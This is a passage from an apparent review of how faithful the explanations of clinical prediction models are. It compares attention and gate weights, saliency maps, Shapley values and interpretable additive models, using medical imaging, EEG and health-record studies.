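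This mixing affects most of the weights. Averaged over all patients, the largest weight usually went to the route that merges all three modalities, so it doesn't identify a source. For heart, kidney and infectious diseases it was 15 to 17%, not far above the 10% that each route would get if all were equal. *PQFA* (2026), which describes a classifier for text and images, interprets its gates more cautiously. They tended to favour the image side, although removing the text reduced performance more. The paper explains that the two sides have already exchanged information when they reach the gate, and warns against reading the gate values as causal attributions to the raw text and image.

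The product αᵣRᵣ also leaves out the route's vector, eᵣ. With a linear output layer, a route adds αᵣRᵣ(θ·eᵣ) to the logit, the same "weight × score" as in the record with three entries. The model computes all the numbers needed to calculate these full contributions, so Hooman and colleagues could have displayed them.

Much of the shift in weights after a data source is removed comes from rescaling, though they present it as evidence that the model adapts. Removing the notes disables six of the ten routes, and the model rescales the coefficients of the remaining four to sum to 1. If each of those four had a coefficient of 0.05, each would rise to 0.25, whether or not the route contained anything useful.

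The performance figures also have a weakness. Every stay used in training had all three modalities, and a model that has never seen a missing modality may respond badly to one. For predicting death, the trained model scored 0.76 with structured data alone, 0.74 with structured data and notes, and 0.70 with structured data and X-rays. Adding X-rays to the structured data made the predictions worse, so some of the fall from 0.80 to 0.70 when the notes are missing must come from how the model handles the remaining data rather than from losing the information in the notes.

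For some groups of conditions, the weights match the effects of removing a modality. Lung diseases had relatively large weights on the X-ray and on notes combined with the X-ray, and their F1 score fell from 0.40 to 0.31 without X-rays, a bigger relative loss than for heart or kidney diseases. The match is weaker for other groups. Structured data had a weight of 32% for complications of medical care and 22% for metabolic diseases. If the weights measured reliance, removing the other modalities should have lowered the score less for complications of medical care than for metabolic diseases. Instead, the score for complications fell by 8.7% without X-rays and 6.5% without notes, while the score for metabolic diseases fell by 1.9% in both cases.

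Hooman and colleagues interpret this mismatch as a gap in the model's reasoning and the stroke result as a shortcut. But if we take agreement as proof that the weights are right and blame the model for any disagreement, no result could show that the weights are wrong. A fairer test would remove one route at a time for each patient and correlate the change in the logit with the route's weight.

### Gated features of a simulated EEG

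Deshmukh and colleagues compared gates with a separate measure of importance. They used an established model of interacting groups of neurons to simulate EEG recordings, the electrical signals that electrodes pick up from the brain. A network then estimated four settings of the simulation, such as how strongly the neurons were connected, from seven summary features of the signal at five electrodes.

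Deshmukh and colleagues used a small gating network to give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 that depended on the recording. They tried both sigmoid and softmax gates. They scored each feature by multiplying its gate weight by the feature's absolute value and averaging over recordings. For comparison, they left out one feature at a time, retrained the network from scratch and measured the fall in R², the share of variation in the true settings that the network's estimates explain. They repeated everything with nine random seeds.

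| Feature | Fall in R² without it | Sigmoid gate score (rank) | Softmax gate score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
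| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Leaving out total signal power did five times as much damage as leaving out any other feature, yet it ranked last or next to last by the gates. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. It was negative in all nine runs and stayed negative whichever single feature Deshmukh and colleagues excluded. Without total signal power, it was −0.41 for both gate types. Using the gates alone, without the size of the feature, weakened the correlation to −0.30 for sigmoid gates and −0.21 for softmax gates.

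R² averaged 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates, so poor performance doesn't explain the result. The two kinds of gate agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. Deshmukh and colleagues call the gates "plausible but not faithful" partly because of this consistency, but consistency doesn't show that people find the explanations convincing.

The choice of features may account for part of the disagreement. Of the seven features, only total signal power measures the signal's strength. The others describe its shape or frequencies, and several overlap. A retrained network can replace the dominant frequency with Hjorth mobility, which also reflects how fast the signal oscillates, but it has no substitute for power. The gated network could therefore have relied heavily on the dominant frequency even though a retrained network can do without it, as with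 creatinine and urea. This overlap doesn't explain the low gate on power, but later layers may have scaled that feature back up, since the size of a gate is not identifiable.

The study also compares at least one kind of gate with removals from a network of a different design, since its 90 training runs include only one set of removals per seed. Replacing a feature with its average inside the trained gated network would have shown more directly whether that network used the feature.

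The study is therefore strong evidence that gates are a poor guide to which measurements are worth collecting, but weaker evidence that they don't reflect how their own network uses its inputs. Its signals were simulated, so the true settings were known, but the data lacked the artefacts and variation of real recordings. Its gates also acted on features of one signal rather than on whole modalities, so the figure of −0.61 may not apply to a model that combines notes with images.

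### Modality weights and integrated gradients

*PiCME* (Golovanevsky, Mahableshwarkar and colleagues, 2025) combined five modalities, or kinds of data, from MIMIC and learned one weight for each. It learned these weights in a preliminary stage without any diagnoses or outcomes, where encoders learned to give similar vectors to different data from the same patient. A recurrent network then read the modalities one after another, and each weight scaled how much its modality added to the network's memory.

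Golovanevsky and colleagues compared the weights with integrated gradients and concluded that the two align.

| Modality | Learned weight | Integrated gradients, death in hospital | Integrated gradients, 25 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.297 | 0.264 | 0.336 |
| Radiology reports | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| Demographics | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.207 |
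| Time series | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

For death in hospital, the two rankings are identical. For the 25 conditions, radiology reports drop from second place to fourth, which gives a rank correlation of 0.7. With only five modalities to rank, neither result is strong evidence.

The results for the time series (vital signs and laboratory values) raise a bigger doubt. They had the smallest weight and attribution, but when Golovanevsky and colleagues trained the gated network without them, the area under the ROC curve for predicting death fell from 0.769 to 0.628. Leaving out the X-rays or the demographics lowered it only to 0.737. The 0.628 result varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 0.075), but an ungated network also lost about 0.06 without the time series.

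The integrated gradients did not show this because they came from a different model, which simply joins the pretrained vectors. In models of that type, adding the time series to the other four modalities didn't help (0.614 with them and 0.630 without). The attributions may well be faithful to the model that produced them, but a hospital can't use them to explain the gated model.

The way the weights were learned also makes them a doubtful measure of importance. During the preliminary stage, each weight multiplied its modality's error, so training could lower the total error by moving weight to whichever modality was easiest to match with the others. Time series were the hardest to match. The weights are also the same for every patient and both tasks, so they can't explain an individual prediction.

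### Modality collapse

In modality collapse, a model that receives several modalities learns to rely on one, often the easiest to learn from, and largely ignores the rest. The gate may not reveal this. If the image encoder produces nearly the same vector for every patient, a gate of 0.5 on the image adds only a constant to the calculation, although it looks as if the image and the other modality contribute equally.

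Fusion can also damage the best modality. In one of the models that Kenneth and colleagues trained on humour, text alone was 74.9% accurate. After they combined text with sound and video using attention in all directions, predictions from the text part of the fused network were only 56.4% accurate, which they call strong-modality collapse. The fall overstates the loss of information because, as they acknowledge, the fused network's output layer was never trained to work with text alone. But the complete network was still less accurate than text alone, at 72.4%.

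Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, propose detecting collapse by occlusion, which works on any model, with or without gates. They cover one part of a modality at a time, such as a patch of an image, a word or a table entry, and record the absolute change in the output. Adding up these changes over all the parts and averaging over patients gives a total Dᵢ for modality i. Its contribution is

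mᵢ = Dᵢ / Σⱼ Dⱼ

The contributions sum to 1. The table shows results for two models that differ only in their image encoder, a convolutional ResNet or a vision transformer. Performance is the area under the ROC curve for the first two datasets. For the third, it is the concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by the time until their cancer returns (0.5 is chance).

| Data | Image encoder | Contribution of the image | Performance, combined | Image alone | Text or table alone |
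|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray and report | ResNet | 59% | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| Chest X-ray and report | Transformer | 2% | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Retinal photograph and patient data | ResNet | 92% | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
| Retinal photograph and patient data | Transformer | 67% | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| Tumour outline from CT and patient data | ResNet | 65% | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |
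| Tumour outline from CT and patient data | Transformer | 0% | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |

In the last row, the model relied entirely on nine variables such as age and weight and ignored the tumour image, even though the same encoder did better with the image alone. This would not be apparent from the model's design, which includes a full branch for images.

The percentages are much less certain, because they depend on how finely the method divides each modality. For the first row, Gapp and colleagues covered the X-ray one patch at a time, using 196 patches, and the report one word at a time. When they divided both into 16 parts instead, the image's contribution fell from 59% to 24%, so the text became the more important modality in the same trained model. The method adds up the changes from all the parts, so a modality cut into more pieces tends to get a larger total. Gapp and colleagues recommend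 the second setting for this model but say that a general rule needs more research. A contribution near zero is more trustworthy. In the second row, the image contributed only 2% even though it was divided into 196 patches, which would tend to raise its total.

Covering one part at a time also can't measure what two modalities contribute together. If an X-ray and a report both show pneumonia, covering either one could make it appear unimportant because the other is still visible. Gapp and colleagues list such interactions among the limits of their method, along with the risk that a covered image is unlike anything the model saw in training.

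## Are post-hoc explanations more faithful than built-in weights?

Some post-hoc methods are more faithful than raw attention weights, but these methods vary widely, and a few hardly depend on the model they are meant to explain. Relevance propagation beat attention on every slide task Hense and colleagues tried, and Grad-CAM beat last-layer attention on breast MRI when its maps were class-specific. But integrated gradients did no better than raw attention in Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit of chest X-ray models.

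### Choosing a method designed for the question

Bastings and Filippova noticed that researchers who display attention weights rarely state what the explanation is for or who will use it. The usual goal is to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and the usual user is a developer who wants to understand or improve the model. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods, their name for gradients, occlusion and relevance propagation, are designed to find those words, whereas attention produces one number per word only as a by-product. They conclude that a developer with this goal has no good reason to prefer attention.

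Bastings and Filippova also point out an inconsistency in testing attention by comparing it with gradients, as Jain and Wallace and others did. The comparison treats gradients as the better guide, so these researchers could have used gradients in the first place. Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They cite a study of machine translation in which saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did.

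This is a good argument for asking a different question about the model, but it doesn't show that saliency methods answer that question correctly. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse a particular method. They concede that some saliency methods have given unreliable or unintuitive results, and that scores for separate words can't fully explain a deep network's prediction. They also accept that attention may suit users with other goals. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster with attention weights trained on human annotations than with ordinary ones. A medical coder looking for the passage that supports a code is a user of this kind.

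### Six methods on health records

Fan, Wu and colleagues (March 2026) compared six attribution methods in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, using diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV. The tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer) and a transformer, which gave nine combinations of task and model. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

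The only attention-based method in the comparison was that of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies attention weights by gradients and applies only to the six combinations with an attention layer. The comparison did not include raw attention. The other methods were integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations), DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a baseline input and passes the differences back layer by layer. GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax, to correct for the fact that when one item loses weight, the others gain it.

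Fan and colleagues scored each method by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing the features ranked as important lowers the predicted probability by 0.40 and removing the other features lowers it by 0.10, the score is 0.40 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.36. The table shows how often each method outscored a random ranking, integrated gradients, and Kernel SHAP.

| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat integrated gradients | Beat Kernel SHAP |
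|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking in three of the nine combinations. For DeepLIFT, all three involved models with attention. LIME fitted its linear model to only 200 altered copies of each record, so a larger sample might have improved its rankings but would have required more computation.

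The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is better than integrated gradients is weak. If each method were equally likely to win each comparison, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four out of six about a third of the time. A count of wins also ignores the margins, which Fan and colleagues describe as narrow whenever integrated gradients didn't come first. Both scores depend on deleting inputs, so the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar record. Gradient-weighted attention did poorly on the transformer for length of stay, but that model was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58 to 59% for the other two models.

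The difference in computing time is much clearer. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, which suggests about 40 hours. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which suggests just under three hours. For a hospital that wants to explain every prediction, computing time may matter more than a small difference in faithfulness.

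Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly". But their version needs a gradient computed after training, so it is itself a post-hoc method. Their results show that attention weights contain useful information once gradients have corrected them, but not that the weights are faithful by themselves.

They also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret. StageAttn was nearly as accurate as StageNet on most measures, although its F1 score for ketoacidosis was 0.06, compared with 0.17 for StageNet. But the study doesn't establish that the extra layer helps. Integrated gradients already work on StageNet without it, and deletion scores from two models are hard to compare.

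### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even if it hardly reflects what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps for CT scans stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned at random, they could not explain anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Paolo and colleagues used the same kind of check on their attention maps.

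Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when all the layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map would probably trace the ribs and the outline of the heart whatever the network had learned.

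Integrated gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions almost at once, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But when they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and a bird in one photograph was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the object's shape appears in the map regardless of the gradients. A radiologist who sees only the size of the attributions, without their signs, could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a real explanation.

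These tests are better at rejecting methods than at ranking them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well on them. Random noise would pass, for example, because it looks different every time. The paper also shows that randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activity in the layers below. Parts of the network with strong activity are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a good map should change only partly. A map that doesn't change at all is still suspect, but a larger change isn't evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

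### Chest X-ray benchmarks

The best-known medical tests of saliency maps date from 2020 to 2022 and used convolutional networks. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two tasks: finding collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and pneumonia. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each map located the disease that experts had marked.

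| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' markings on other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is a fixed map that does not depend on the patient or the model. Only XRAI did significantly better than this map on either task. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease should train a network to do that.

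Arun and colleagues also ran the parameter test, which five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. XRAI, which located disease best, was not sensitive enough to the model's parameters to pass on either. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although Adebayo, a co-author of this study, had found that it failed. The criteria differed, and whether a method passes depends on the threshold. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its map after full randomisation was less similar to the original than two randomly chosen patients' maps were to each other.

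Retraining also changed the maps. On pneumothorax, maps from two training runs of the same network had a structural similarity of 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method (1 means identical), while two networks trained to outline the disease had a similarity of 0.98. So attention weights are not the only explanations that vary between training runs. None of the eight methods passed every test.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others repeated the task as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 24.0% lower than the second group's (26.6% in an earlier version of the paper). It was also 29.4% worse at placing its brightest point inside the outline.

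Grad-CAM's results varied widely around this average. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% better. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from such a coarse map. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model was very accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the model or from Grad-CAM. The model may have recognised these patients from something other than the device, or Grad-CAM may have missed what the model used.

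A newer benchmark on the same X-rays offers a way to judge such scores. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) compared three post-hoc methods with a network that scores 64 patches of the X-ray separately and averages the scores. Because the network calculates its output from the patch scores, a map of them should be faithful at the level of patches. The map's brightest point was inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM, 32.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.3% for Eigen-CAM. The figure for a radiologist was 81.4%.

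A low score for Grad-CAM is weak evidence that it is unfaithful if even a map taken directly from the calculation misses the outline more than half the time. Enlarged hearts show one reason for the misses. Radiologists outline the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges. For this finding, the benchmark radiologist's chosen point was inside the outline 97% of the time, compared with 38% for Grad-CAM. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. Grad-CAM++ had the best overlap on correctly detected findings, but the patch map did best when the score also counted false alarms and missed findings.

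Wienholt and colleagues themselves warn against treating localisation as faithfulness. If a network detected fractures only from a letter "R" on the image, a map highlighting random bones would sometimes hit a fracture and so score better than a faithful map highlighting the letter. In a real example, the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four maps highlighted a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with such tubes, so the network had probably learned a shortcut. The post-hoc maps were useful here because they highlighted the tube rather than disease.

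Scores can be much higher on other tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the lesion in 91% of 912 CT images, and the average overlap with the radiologists' outlines was 0.72. Three radiologists were 96.7% accurate without the Grad-CAM maps and 99.9% with them. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan twice.

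### Credit for tests that nobody performed

Shapley values have a firmer mathematical basis than most saliency maps, but they can still mislead when a patient's data are incomplete. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. A transformer predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months, using six modalities: MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for protein deposits in the brain), spinal fluid, genotype, cognitive tests and demographics.

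All 307 people had complete data, so Kamalov could hide any combination of the first four modalities, recompute the explanation and later restore the data to see what changed. With six modalities there are only 64 possible combinations, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. He then measured how much of the total attribution went to the hidden modalities:

phantom share = Σ |φₖ| over hidden modalities / Σ |φₖ| over all modalities

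where φₖ is the Shapley value of modality k. For example, if cognition gets 10 points of risk, MRI gets −6 and a PET scan that nobody performed gets 4, the phantom share is 4/20, or 20%.

Computing a Shapley value also requires a reference, which sets the value a modality takes before it is added to the others. Kamalov tried two references. The mean reference sets every feature to its average in the training data, while the background reference uses the actual values of a sample of training participants and averages the predictions. The table shows the average phantom share for five ways of handling missing data.

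| What replaces the missing modality | Area under the ROC curve | Phantom share, mean reference | Phantom share, background reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training averages | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Values estimated from the patient's other data | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Training averages plus a "missing" flag | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| A learned placeholder | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Nothing (the model skips it) | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

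With the background reference, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to data that the model never received. This share rose with each additional missing modality, reaching 28% to 45% when all four were missing. When only one modality was missing, the share was largest if that modality was PET, at up to 20.9%.

The 0% in the first row follows from how the calculation works. It adds modalities one at a time, replacing each one's reference value with the value the model received for the patient. If the PET scan is missing, the model received the training average, which is also the mean reference. Adding the scan therefore changes nothing, whichever modalities came before it, and its Shapley value is zero for any model. The filled-in scan still enters the prediction like any other input.

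With the background reference, PET can get a nonzero share even when the patient was never scanned. Suppose the model adds 30 points of risk if the amyloid level is above a cut-off and nothing otherwise, and 40% of the background sample are above it. PET then adds 12 points on average. If the average level is below the cut-off, the filled-in scan adds nothing, so PET gets −12 points. This happens only because the model has a threshold. In a purely linear model, the average prediction equals the prediction for average inputs, so PET would get zero with both references as long as the background sample had the same averages. Kamalov recommends the background reference as the default and argues that nobody can interpret a phantom share without knowing the reference.

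He defines a faithful attribution as one that gives no credit to missing data. This is stricter than faithfulness to the model, because the model did process the filled-in value, and an attribution that includes its effect can be accurate. It becomes misleading when a clinician takes the credit as a finding about the patient. In the last row of the table, the model skips the missing modality and can't give it any attention weight, so a display of the weights would correctly show nothing. The Shapley values still assign it 13.1%, because they compare the prediction with what the model would have predicted for people who had the scan.

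Some of the phantom credit may also reflect real information. Kamalov notes that whether a participant had a PET scan or a spinal fluid test depended on the study phase, the site and the participant's consent, so a missing test can itself provide information about the patient. However, the models in this experiment learned from people with complete data, and any modalities missing during training were removed at random. The absence of a test should therefore have given the models little information about the outcome.

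Correlation between the modalities is another likely source. A person with poor memory scores is more likely to have amyloid deposits, so a program that estimates the missing scan from the other data will tend to fill in a high value. The Shapley calculation then credits PET with information that came from the memory test. This would fit the results, since estimating missing values gave the highest phantom share with both references.

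Kamalov also had four language models turn the attributions into short reports for physicians. The three open models mentioned only 48% of the missing modalities when the prompt didn't name them and 88% when it did. The odds that these models cited a missing test as evidence doubled over the full range of phantom share, from 0 to 100%, so a rise of 20 percentage points corresponds to only about 15% higher odds.

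Telling a physician whether to order the missing test was harder. Restoring a hidden PET scan changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data. When the open language models stated whether a missing test would change the prediction, they were right only 27% to 41% of the time. An attribution doesn't contain that information, since it describes the prediction the model made, not the one it would make with new data. Accuracy rose to 69% when a program checked each statement against the model's prediction with the data restored. A hospital can't restore a test it never did, but it could run the model on several possible results.

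### The same patients under two fusion methods

SHAP values can also change when a developer combines the same data in a different way. In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (September 2026), Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues trained networks on 6,479 records, each with an MRI scan and seven clinical variables, to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. One network joined the image and clinical vectors end to end, and another combined them with cross-attention, in which the image determines how much weight the clinical data get. Their areas under the ROC curve were almost the same, at 0.850 and 0.855.

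Brima and colleagues show SHAP values from both networks for the same three people. The two networks gave each person the same diagnosis, wrongly classifying the healthy one as mildly impaired, but the contributions of the clinical variables differed between the networks. The researchers take this as a sign that the fusion method affects the evidence behind a prediction. With SHAP values for three people and one trained network of each kind, they can't separate the effect of the fusion method from ordinary variation between training runs.

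The difference need not be an error, because SHAP explains a specific model, and these are two different models. Suppose one network adds 4 points of risk for every point lost on a memory test, while another adds 2 points for every point lost on either the memory test or a test of thinking speed. A patient who scores 5 points below average on both tests gets 20 points of extra risk from either network. SHAP attributes all 20 points to the memory test in the first network and 10 in the second, and both explanations are correct. The difference would be a warning sign if the model had stayed the same, or if the two networks gave the same output for every possible input, because exact Shapley values with the same reference must then be equal.

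Brima and colleagues likewise write that a change in attribution doesn't by itself show that a model has failed. Some attributions differ between patients simply because their plots explain whichever diagnosis the network predicted. When the prediction changes from "healthy" to "Alzheimer's disease", the SHAP values measure contributions to a different output.

The overall ranking of the variables was more stable. A short cognitive test, the Mini-Mental State Examination, came first both in the original data and in 1,703 records from another study. The rankings by SHAP and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.94 and 0.96. This agreement supports the claim that the networks relied on the test. It is weaker evidence about the biology of the disease, because doctors use such tests to make the diagnosis that the networks were trained to predict.

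The built-in weight would not have helped here. In the cross-attention network, the image attends to a single vector that contains all the clinical data, and a softmax over one score is always 1. The clinical data therefore receive the same weight for every patient, although Brima and colleagues describe the design as reweighting them for each patient. SHAP can at least distinguish between the seven variables.

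## Should clinical models be built to explain themselves?

A hospital could avoid many of the problems with attention weights and post-hoc methods by using a model that people can read directly. This is often practical for structured data such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. It is much harder for notes, scans and EEG recordings, where designers can usually make only the last part of a network readable.

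### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject, such as a short list of rules or a risk score that can only rise with age.

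Rudin's main argument is against explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the simpler model must be wrong in some cases. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The argument is strongest against methods that imitate the black box, such as LIME. Even there, a hospital could run the black box and its imitation on each patient and see when their predictions differ. It couldn't tell whether they agree for the same reasons, which is a more serious problem. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history may never use race, but race is correlated with both. A second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule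 about race, which would be a false explanation of the first model.

Other post-hoc methods don't imitate the model. In the record with three entries, the heart failure admission contributed exactly 0.60 to the logit. That figure is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't show what the model would do with a different record. Rudin objects to incomplete explanations too. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same attention map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Such a map may show which part of the image matters, but not how the network uses it.

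Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She makes her strongest claim about structured data with meaningful features, where she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting rearrest that uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data that they could then correct.

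For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. She also accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, which is informative but is one researcher's experience. The clinical results are mixed. On hospital notes, a logistic regression predicted death within a year about as well as an LSTM with attention, but RETAIN clearly beat a logistic regression without timing information.

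Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would show the difference in accuracy in each case without deciding in advance how much accuracy a hospital should give up for interpretability.

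### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem the project ran into. The most accurate models were neural networks, but a less accurate system that learned readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

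The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a tool that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent high-risk patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a lower risk for pregnant women who had received intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could change the coefficient.

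Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model that includes pairs of features:

logit = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The pneumonia model has 46 features and ten pairs, so 56 graphs show all of it except the constant β₀. The table compares this method's area under the ROC curve with those of other methods for predicting pneumonia deaths and, on a much larger dataset, readmission within 30 days.

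| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable additive model was the best on pneumonia and nearly tied for best on readmission. The table doesn't include the original neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so the additive model probably lost little or no performance compared with them.

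The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, but a user can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contained no values in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as 0.

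The asthma example is good evidence for inspecting a model before using it, but weaker evidence against post-hoc methods. A plot of SHAP values for all the patients would probably have shown that the neural network also treated asthma as protective. The additive model still has an advantage, because its graphs show the whole model and deleting one has a known effect on every prediction. A large attention weight on asthma, by contrast, would have looked as if the model associated asthma with higher risk.

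Finding an error by inspection also depends on what the reader knows. The asthma graph looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. Correcting the error is harder, because deleting the graph makes the model treat asthma as neutral, and no one can estimate from the data how high the risk would be without intensive care.

### Validation instead of explanation

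Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can assure a clinician that a particular prediction is sound. They give priority to validation, which means testing the predictions thoroughly on new patients, including some at other hospitals. They also caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

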